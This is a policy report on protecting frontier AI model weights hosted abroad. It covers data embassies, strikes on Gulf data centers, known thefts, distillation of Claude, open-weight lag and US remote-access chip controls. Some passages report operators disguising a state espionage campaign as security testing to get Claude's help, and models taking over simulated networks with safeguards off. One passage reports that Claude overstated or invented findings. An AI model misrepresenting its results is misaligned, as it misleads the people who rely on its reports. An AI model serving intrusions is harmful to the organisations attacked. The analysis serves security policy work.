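The best evidence that frontier weights are already in the Gulf is Microsoft's statement in November 2025 that its chips in the UAE gave customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Microsoft did not name the versions, which may have been older or smaller than the developers' best models.

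In September, AWS listed the UAE among the places where customers could call Fable 5.1, although Just Security had reported two months earlier that AWS's servers there were offline. AWS may have restored them by then, or it may have sent the requests to another country.

The confirmed locations of Fable 5 in mid-2026 were the United States, Ireland and Japan, which are not usually thought of as having weak cybersecurity law. The claim that developers keep frontier weights in countries with weak law is therefore partly true of the UAE, if broad state access counts as weak law, and unproven for most other places. The claim could become truer once Stargate UAE is in full use, since OpenAI would have little reason to rent a cluster that large and run only old models on it.

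Developers could publish which classes of model they run in each host country without revealing the exact buildings. Governments could then concentrate on the few hosts that matter. The information would also help attackers, but a well-funded intelligence service can probably work out much of it already.

### Data embassies

A host country can try to reassure foreign customers by agreeing not to apply its own law to their data. This arrangement is called a data embassy because the protection resembles that of a diplomatic mission. Estonia set up the first data embassy, in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement, to keep backups of important government records out of an invader's reach. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian part of the data center without permission. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in its data centers stay under the law of the customer's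 country.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would go further and offer three kinds of site:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data center for its own use, with diplomatic-style immunities set out in a treaty.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the data center under the law of a foreign state that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would hold customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the kingdom had approved, and Saudi courts would help to enforce that state's orders.

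The Saudi communications regulator published the draft in April 2025 and took comments until mid-May. The kingdom does not appear to have enacted it.

If enacted, a proposed Saudi law might let a US developer keep model weights in Saudi Arabia under US law. That would limit compelled access to the weights, because a formal demand from Saudi officials would breach the kingdom's own law, and perhaps a treaty. The US government would have grounds to object.

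The promise would depend on the Saudi government, which could repeal the law, claim an emergency or seek access in secret. The developer would have no independent Saudi authority to appeal to. The site would also still need local police, electricity and staff. A data embassy would make theft by others harder only if the foreign state's law required better security and someone had the right to inspect the site. The United States has no general federal security duty for private data centers, so applying its law to a Saudi site might protect model weights from the Saudi state but leave them no safer from criminals.

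### The Iranian strikes of 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iran retaliated against US partners in the Gulf. Data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were among the first targets of its drones and missiles, according to Just Security. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus.

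A cybersecurity law can require backups and a plan for restoring service, but it cannot protect a data center from a missile. Bahrain's promise to apply foreign law to foreign data did not help either. This risk depends on the host country's location, alliances and air defenses, which a comparison of security laws does not cover.

A strike mainly threatens the availability of a model rather than the secrecy of its weights. The developer has other copies, and any weights in a chip's working memory disappear when the power fails. But the disks may survive in a damaged building that many strangers can enter. Encryption protects the data on them if the keys are stored elsewhere. A provider that hurriedly moves its customers to other countries may also copy weights to sites it has not prepared for them.

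The war may reduce the amount of compute in the Gulf. A Just Security analysis modeled a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. But satellite images suggested in July that work on the Stargate campus was continuing, and the companies involved may accept lower returns for access to Gulf money and electricity.

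## What state-sponsored intrusions show about where attackers strike

A poorly protected copy of a model's weights in the Gulf or Southeast Asia endangers frontier AI only if capable attackers would choose it over copies elsewhere and stealing it would give them something they could not get another way. The best evidence would be known thefts by states, but by early December 2026 no government, court or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft up to December 2025, and the incidents made public since involved other secrets.

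That leaves a few cases in which AI companies or their suppliers lost less valuable material, and two in which weights leaked without any known state involvement.

### Known losses and where they began

| Case | Who was responsible | What they took | Where they got it | Role of weak law in a host country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, an employee | Designs for AI chips and supercomputer software | Google's own network in the United States | None apparent |
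| OpenAI, early 2023 | A hacker, apparently without government ties | Details of how its AI products work | A staff forum at a US company | None apparent |
| Meta, 2023 | Unknown | All the weights of its LLaMA model | A copy shared with outside researchers | Unknown |
| Mistral, early 2024 | An employee of a customer | The weights of an older model | The customer's copy | Unknown |
| Mercor, March 2026 | The hacking groups TeamPCP and Lapsus$ | Customer and training data | A software tool used by a US company | None apparent |

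The intruder who broke into OpenAI in 2023 read an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the intruder probably got no training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach, but not the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former program manager there, warned that a state such as China could just as easily have broken in.

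Over about a year from May 2022, Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential material by uploading them to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists among the stolen material designs for Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. Ding told potential investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would make it possible to build an AI supercomputer.

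Prosecutors called Ding's thefts espionage for China, and in January 2026 a jury agreed. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew the thefts would do so, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The case is therefore not a proven state operation. The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, though Ding is appealing. The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet they succeeded for about a year at one of the world's richest technology companies. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, which did not deter Ding. He was sentenced to one day short of a year, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced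 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

Mercor, a San Francisco company, supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* traces its breach to malicious code that TeamPCP put into LiteLLM, a free tool for building AI software, in late March 2026. Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data and offered it at auction. The gang said it held about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, according to SANS (2026), a US security training organization. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that Mercor confirmed the breach but did not immediately answer questions about the gang's claim.

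The attack affected thousands of companies, and Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter cites a person familiar with the case who said Mercor had paid a ransom. It adds that hackers linked to North Korea carried out one of the largest attacks in the same wave, but does not connect them to Mercor.

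Complete weights leaked only in the Meta and Mistral cases. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted the files online about a week after Meta announced the model. Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer. Both leaks came from people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with a copy.

### What the pattern supports

Nothing public suggests that weak law in a host country helped any of these people. They used whatever access they had or could find: an employee's account, a staff forum, a customer's copy, or a widely used tool. This fits the view that attackers go where they already have a way in, and counts against the premise that they seek out the country with the weakest law.

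But most of these thefts took things that developers keep in offices and on company networks, which are mostly in the United States. Developers have reason to put weights in a rented data center in Abu Dhabi, but not chip designs or internal discussions, so someone looking for weights might choose a different target.

The United States also has strong law only in some respects. It has capable investigators and severe penalties for stealing trade secrets, but federal law imposed no general duty on AI developers to protect their systems, and California's law on frontier developers took effect only in January 2026. Someone who judges countries by their protective duties could therefore say that the three US cases happened in a country with weak law. That would support a link between weak law and theft, but the country with weak law would be the United States itself.

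Foreign law did matter after Ding's theft, because the companies that stood to benefit were in China, where US courts have little power. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned five entities connected with Ding in October 2026. A country can encourage theft by sheltering the people who use the stolen material, even if it hosts no copy of anyone's model. Stricter rules for data centers in host countries would not change that.

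### Why the known cases may mislead

Attackers might strike mostly in the United States because most of the targets are there. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute is in the United States. If three attackers had chosen sites at random in proportion to compute, there would be about a 37% chance (0.72³) that all three struck there. Frontier developers' offices are probably even more concentrated in the United States than their chips, so three US cases are weak evidence about what attackers prefer.

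Thefts in the United States are also more likely to become public. US companies have large security teams, prosecutors publish indictments, and journalists have sources inside the developers. The *New York Times* reported the OpenAI breach more than a year after the company told its staff. In a country with few investigators or a tightly controlled press, the victim might never notice a theft, or might not disclose it. If the host government took the weights, the law might forbid local employees to tell anyone.

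This bias can be large. Suppose, as a made-up example, that thieves had stolen weights from foreign sites five times, and each theft had the same chance of becoming public. The probability of hearing about none of them would be only 3% if that chance were 50%, but 59% if it were 10%. The lack of known cases abroad is therefore good evidence only if such cases would usually become public.

The bias is probably smaller for criminals than for states. A gang that wants a ransom or a buyer has to reveal what it has, as Lapsus$ did with Mercor, and it can do so wherever the victim is. No closed frontier model has been publicly auctioned, which is some evidence that criminals have not stolen one from a weakly protected site. An intelligence service has reason to hide a theft, because its copy is worth more if the developer does not know about it.

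Security companies such as CrowdStrike publish yearly counts of intrusions by state-linked groups, but these counts do not solve the problem. A company mostly sees attacks on its own customers, who are more numerous in rich countries, and it sells protection against the threat it counts. A higher count can mean more attacks, more customers or better detection.

A large cloud provider could run a better test by comparing attempted break-ins at its own sites in different countries. Attempts are much more common than successful thefts, and the provider detects them with similar tools everywhere. It could publish the comparison without revealing how any attack worked. If attempts per site were no higher in countries with weak cybersecurity law, the premise that attackers favor those countries would lose most of its support.

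The cases known so far make it modestly less likely that attackers look for countries with weak cybersecurity law. They are stronger evidence for the narrower claim that attackers can steal from an AI company even where the law is not weak.

### Cheaper attacks and more attackers

AI is changing who can carry out a serious intrusion, and this may change where attackers strike. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to spy on about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the operators disguised the campaign as defensive security testing and left an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to Claude. They succeeded against a small number of targets. Claude also overstated or invented some of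 its findings, so people had to check them.

Groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have all used advanced AI agents in attacks, according to *The AI Security Landscape* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up.

The best measurements of whether AI models can take over company networks without human help come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models on simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of these networks, a small, weakly defended one called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

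Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

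Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were much below 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 5%. The real-world rate would probably be lower, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

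The lack of defenders in the Zero Energy runs may matter most. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found attacks by the AI models of the time noisy and fairly easy to detect. An alert security team might therefore have stopped some of the runs. If so, laws that make data centers monitor their networks and respond to alarms could still protect model weights, provided someone checks that operators comply.

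Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August 2026 that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet give them access where basic security is sound. The AI-run campaigns seen until then supported this view, since they relied on familiar failings such as old software and default passwords. The Zero Energy result weakens the argument, because the models found their own ways into a hardened network. Good basic security still removes the easiest targets, but it may no longer be enough against an attacker with the best models.

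The NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity authority, has judged it highly likely that AI tools will enable a wider range of state and non-state actors to carry out intrusions. A smaller state that could not afford a large team of hackers may soon be able to attempt intrusions that were once possible only for the leading cyber powers.

Cheaper attacks make the weakest-link argument more plausible in one way. A skilled team that needs many months for an operation has to choose its target in advance, and will probably choose a site where it already has contacts or a stolen password. At $168 an attempt, trying 30 sites would cost about $5,000, so an attacker could find the weakest one by trying them all.

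AI hackers work remotely, mainly by finding flaws in software. If one cloud company runs the same software at all 30 sites, a flaw in it exposes all of them, whatever the local law requires. The weak site would be the one where staff had delayed an update or ignored an alarm. Laws can affect these habits, but so can the company's internal rules. The host country's police and courts matter most when someone tries to enter a guarded building or recruit a technician, and AI helps less with those attacks.

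### Copying a model's abilities through its public service

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing the file. In distillation, a company sends many questions or tasks to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The strong model can also grade another model's answers, and the grades can guide further training. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

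In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and used Claude as a grader. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes similar reports that month from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of getting around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to copy its Gemini models.

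The totals are Anthropic's count, and outsiders cannot easily check them. They imply an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. Commercial intermediaries ran the accounts. One intermediary managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

None of this required a host country with weak cybersecurity law. Even if the developers' data centers had been in the best-protected buildings in the United States, the fraudulent accounts could still have collected the answers through the normal service. Anthropic responded with measures that protect the service rather than the model file. It introduced stricter identity checks for the kinds of access that the fraudulent accounts used most often, and software that recognizes suspicious patterns of use.

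If a legal gap helped, it was partly in US law. Just Security points out that a model's answers may not count as trade secrets, and that US prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China. It argues that the companies have so far faced no meaningful consequences, and proposes export restrictions, followed by financial sanctions if necessary. These measures could make distillation riskier for large companies with foreign business, but would do less to deter small intermediaries that can reopen under a new name.

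Distillation weakens the premise that theft of weights makes frontier AI less safe, because it offers another way to get some of the same abilities. Just Security says the gain from any one distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the ability copied and the skill of the company doing the copying. But a distilled model is only a partial copy, while someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities that the public service blocks. Distillation also works only on models that the developer has made available, so anyone who wants an unreleased model has to steal it.

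### Open-weight models a few months behind

The most important limit on what security can achieve is that some developers publish their weights. How much harm developers prevent by guarding a closed model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Just Security reports that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of about seven months since 2023.

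In hacking, open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The best open model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated network called The Last Ones. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

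A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched. The safeguards on GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro hardly hindered the tests. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

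How far open models lag behind closed ones varies widely by ability. In July 2026, the UK institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI. It finished a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished in six or seven. On average it reached step 17 of 32, about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. But on 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of about 20 tasks. An open model may therefore be a few months behind on routine work and further behind on the abilities that worry governments most.

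The institute also warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the large advances that closed ones made from April 2026. If the 4-to-7-month lag held, an open-weight model would be able to beat a network like Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. It could take longer if open-model developers lack the compute to keep up or stop publishing their best work.

No security rule for data centers can stop a developer from publishing its own model. A developer in one country can release a model as capable as one that another country is guarding, and the release affects everyone. Publication resembles the best-shot rule, under which the largest contribution determines the outcome, except that here the outcome may be harmful. The country that matters is the one whose developers publish the most capable open models. In 2026 that is China, whose cybersecurity law may be strict.

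### When a stolen copy matters most

Those who think theft adds little have other arguments besides the short lag. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price, so customers would have no reason to switch. For many ordinary purposes, paying for the official service is also much easier than stealing the model, and a similar model may be available for free half a year later.

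Banerjee makes an exception for models that are not publicly available, and the case for strict security is strongest there. RAND warned that stolen weights would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". This is also true of a released model, since the thief avoids the filters, monitoring and risk of a ban that paying customers face. But a thief who steals an unreleased model also gains abilities that the public does not have, including most of the people who defend computer systems.

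Someone who steals a model's weights t months after training ends stays ahead of the public for about D + L − t months, where D is the number of months from the end of training to the model's release and L is the number of months from release until a comparable open-weight model appears. If D is 2, an invented figure, and L is between 4 and 7, as the AI Security Institute found for hacking, a theft on the day training ends gives a lead of 6 to 9 months, while a theft three months after release (t = 5) gives a lead of only 1 to 4.

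Even a few months can be valuable to an attacker. The institute describes the lag as a time when people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards. An attacker who steals a model early gets those abilities before defenders have finished this work. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A stolen copy of that model would have been much more dangerous before software companies repaired those flaws than afterward.

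OpenAI's Astra is a more recent example. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI said it had expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls. In December, the AI Security Institute judged that the Zero Energy result supported the Critical rating. An attacker who had stolen Astra in August could have used it without safeguards, including to break into other AI developers and steal their models.

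Before a model is released, the few existing copies are usually close to the people training and testing it. By the time copies reach cloud regions abroad, the model has begun to lose its lead. The thefts that would do the most harm are therefore most likely at the developer's main training and testing sites, which for OpenAI and Anthropic are probably still mostly in the United States.

If a poorly protected foreign site receives the newest model as soon as it launches, the site is most dangerous in the first weeks after the launch. The danger would be greater if developers began to train or test unreleased models in countries such as the UAE, because the weights would be stored there when they were most valuable to a thief. A cluster as large as Stargate UAE could be useful for this work as well as for serving customers.

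## Overseeing computing power across borders

Compute oversight means knowing who uses large amounts of compute and being able to refuse them access. It is a separate task from protecting model weights, and a data center can do one well and fail at the other. For example, a data center with good guards, encryption and carefully vetted staff can still rent its chips to a customer that a government has forbidden. The two tasks are connected because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model and will look for a provider that does little to check its customers.

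A host country could decide who may use the chips in its data centers, but Malaysia, for example, was still considering a law to monitor them in November 2026. The main restrictions on chips there come from the United States. If US law can govern chips wherever they are, overseeing computing power may depend less on host countries with weak laws than protecting model weights does.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

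The US controls chips made abroad with US technology through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to advanced AI chips sent anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and installed in Johor therefore remains subject to US law.

A company may need a US license to export an advanced chip, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country. A transfer includes a change in who uses the chip or what they use it for, even if the chip doesn't move. The license requirement for advanced chips sent to Chinese companies' sites outside China dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

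In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley explains why renting chips needed no license. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The customer sent data to a machine and got results back, but never received the machine or a copy of controlled software.

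That distinction matters little to a company training an AI model, because renting thousands of chips for months is almost as useful as owning them. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company barred from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, could still rent them from cloud providers.

Congress tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

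The same month, BIS added customer checks to the conditions for selling certain chips to China itself. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must rigorously screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Sales of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of that product's US sales. These conditions did not apply to a data center in Malaysia that rented chips to a Chinese company.

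### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap without waiting for Congress by issuing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it takes effect immediately but is open to public comment until January 19, 2027.

The most important part is an end-use control. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the group of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The restriction depends on where the customer is based and covers data centers "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new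 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

An amount is significant if all the chips the customers can use add up to more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. Compute at "linked data centers" is counted together, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that operate as a single whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them.

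The control also applies when a data center changes how it uses its chips. If it buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license at that point, even if someone else imported the chips. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove this requirement. Some US export rules exempt foreign products with only a small share of US content, but this one does not.

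Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately ignores the evidence. A provider therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who its customers are. Data centers and chip exporters must check each customer, including whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls it. The rule doesn't ban these services outright, since BIS reviews license applications case by case.

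Data centers that already provided this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this weak penalty, which threatens an operator's future chip supply, because continuing an old service may not count as exporting or transferring anything. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over the service itself. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

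The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But large Chinese internet companies both run recommender systems and develop AI models, and the same chips can be used for both. A provider that cannot see what its customer is running would have to trust the customer's description.

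A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them there, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips may end up with users or in places the United States has not approved. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

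BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the US export control system. These threats give host governments a reason to supervise their data centers even if their own law does not require it.

The rule could slow Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. If the rule works, open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 could fall further behind closed ones, and a stolen closed model would stay ahead of them for longer.

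### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's published specifications, the main version of its H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760
- Operations in a year at 40% of top speed: 760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

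The result is close to 10²⁵, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A customer just under the US threshold would therefore need about a year to train a model that reached the EU threshold.

The choice of chip hardly affects the number of operations, because TPP already takes speed into account. A slower version of the H100 has a TPP of about 12,100, so about 990 of them would reach the threshold and together do the same amount of work. The assumptions that matter are utilization (the share of top speed that a training run achieves) and the length of the numbers, because chips can usually perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones at the same TPP.

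| Number length | Utilization | Operations in a year at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 30% | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 bits | 40% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 bits | 50% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 bits | 40% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

All four results are within a factor of two of the EU's threshold. This may be a coincidence, since the US threshold limits how much compute customers can use at any one time, while the EU threshold counts all the compute that went into a model.

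The threshold is low compared with what frontier training needs. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, a customer at the US threshold would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the cutoff in California's law on frontier developers. To finish in 90 days, the customer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold. It might try to rent slightly less than the threshold from each of 43 unconnected providers, but the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites well enough for that might make them count as linked data centers.

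Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which can probably hold a frontier model, has a TPP of about 2.9 million. A customer could therefore rent four racks and stay below the threshold. The four racks would use about half a megawatt, also too little for the UK's proposed data center rules to apply. The US control could seriously hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model abroad, but it would not stop a small group from running a stolen one.

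### Who would notice a breach in the UAE

The UAE is not one of the five countries that face the new license requirement, but its July exemption does not override controls on how chips are used. G42 should therefore need a license to import chips if it knows it will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. It should also need one if it imports the chips for other customers and later decides to provide that much to Chinese companies instead.

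It would be harder to find out whether G42 had done so. The US export control officer stationed in the UAE can visit a data center and count its servers, but could not tell from the visit whether Chinese engineers were using them from Shanghai. Satellite images can show how large a site is but not who is renting it. The evidence would be in contracts, payments and login records, most of which the operator holds.

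At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 760 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, and a provider normally knows who is paying that much. By contrast, the fraudulent accounts that Chinese developers used to copy Claude's abilities could pass for ordinary customers. A developer trying to hide a contract this large would more likely use an intermediary, such as a company in Singapore that rents the chips and gives the developer access to them. The control also covers this indirect access, but a provider would discover it only by investigating its customer's customers.

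Microsoft and Oracle have strong reasons to investigate, because US authorities can demand their records and punish them at home. G42 also has a lot to lose, since its approval is temporary. But its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so a local official who noticed a forbidden customer might not be free to report it. Unless US officials can inspect G42's records, they would have to rely on the company's honesty, a whistleblower or intelligence.

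### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company that the United States put on its trade blacklist in November 2026, shows how long enforcement can take. The notice adding Megaspeed and six related companies cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice does not state that a diversion occurred. For any item subject to US export law, each company now needs a license, which officials will normally refuse.

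Johnson cites press reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Justice Department has been conducting a criminal investigation into suspected transfers.

*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). But Huang also testified that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways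 from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). US officials' suspicion of Megaspeed is well documented, but neither the blacklisting nor the investigation proves that its chips reached China.

Diversion and remote access can also be hard to tell apart from outside. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. If so, Alibaba could have used the chips without their leaving Malaysia. BIS's 2009 advice suggests that such a rental did not require a license before November 19, although that could depend on the details of the contract. The new control would cover the rental if Alibaba used enough compute.

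According to AiSeek's news digest *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and US and Singaporean officials jointly inspected a site that June. The US blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months later. By then, a company could have trained several models on the chips, and nobody could take away the abilities those models had gained.

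The joint inspection also shows why host countries still matter for enforcement. US officials cannot enter a data center in Singapore, interview its staff or seize its records without local help. Singapore provided that help, but Malaysia lacked proper records of who was importing advanced Nvidia chips. US law applies equally in both countries, but officials can enforce it only as well as local records and cooperation allow.

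BIS may also find it harder to get help from industry. Powers (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with companies, which adds to the burden of complying. This could be a mistake for a control that relies on companies to investigate their own customers. A small provider that does not understand what counts as a linked data center may break the rule by accident or refuse lawful business to be safe.

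### Objections to the rule

Companies that cannot get US chips may buy Chinese ones, which are outside this kind of US control unless they contain US technology. The United States would then lose the sale and its oversight of the customer. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chipmakers' trade group, raised a broader form of this concern about the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced. SIA (2025) warned that the plan could undermine US leadership. It also objected that the plan set quotas for countries and covered mainstream products regardless of how customers used them or how many they bought.

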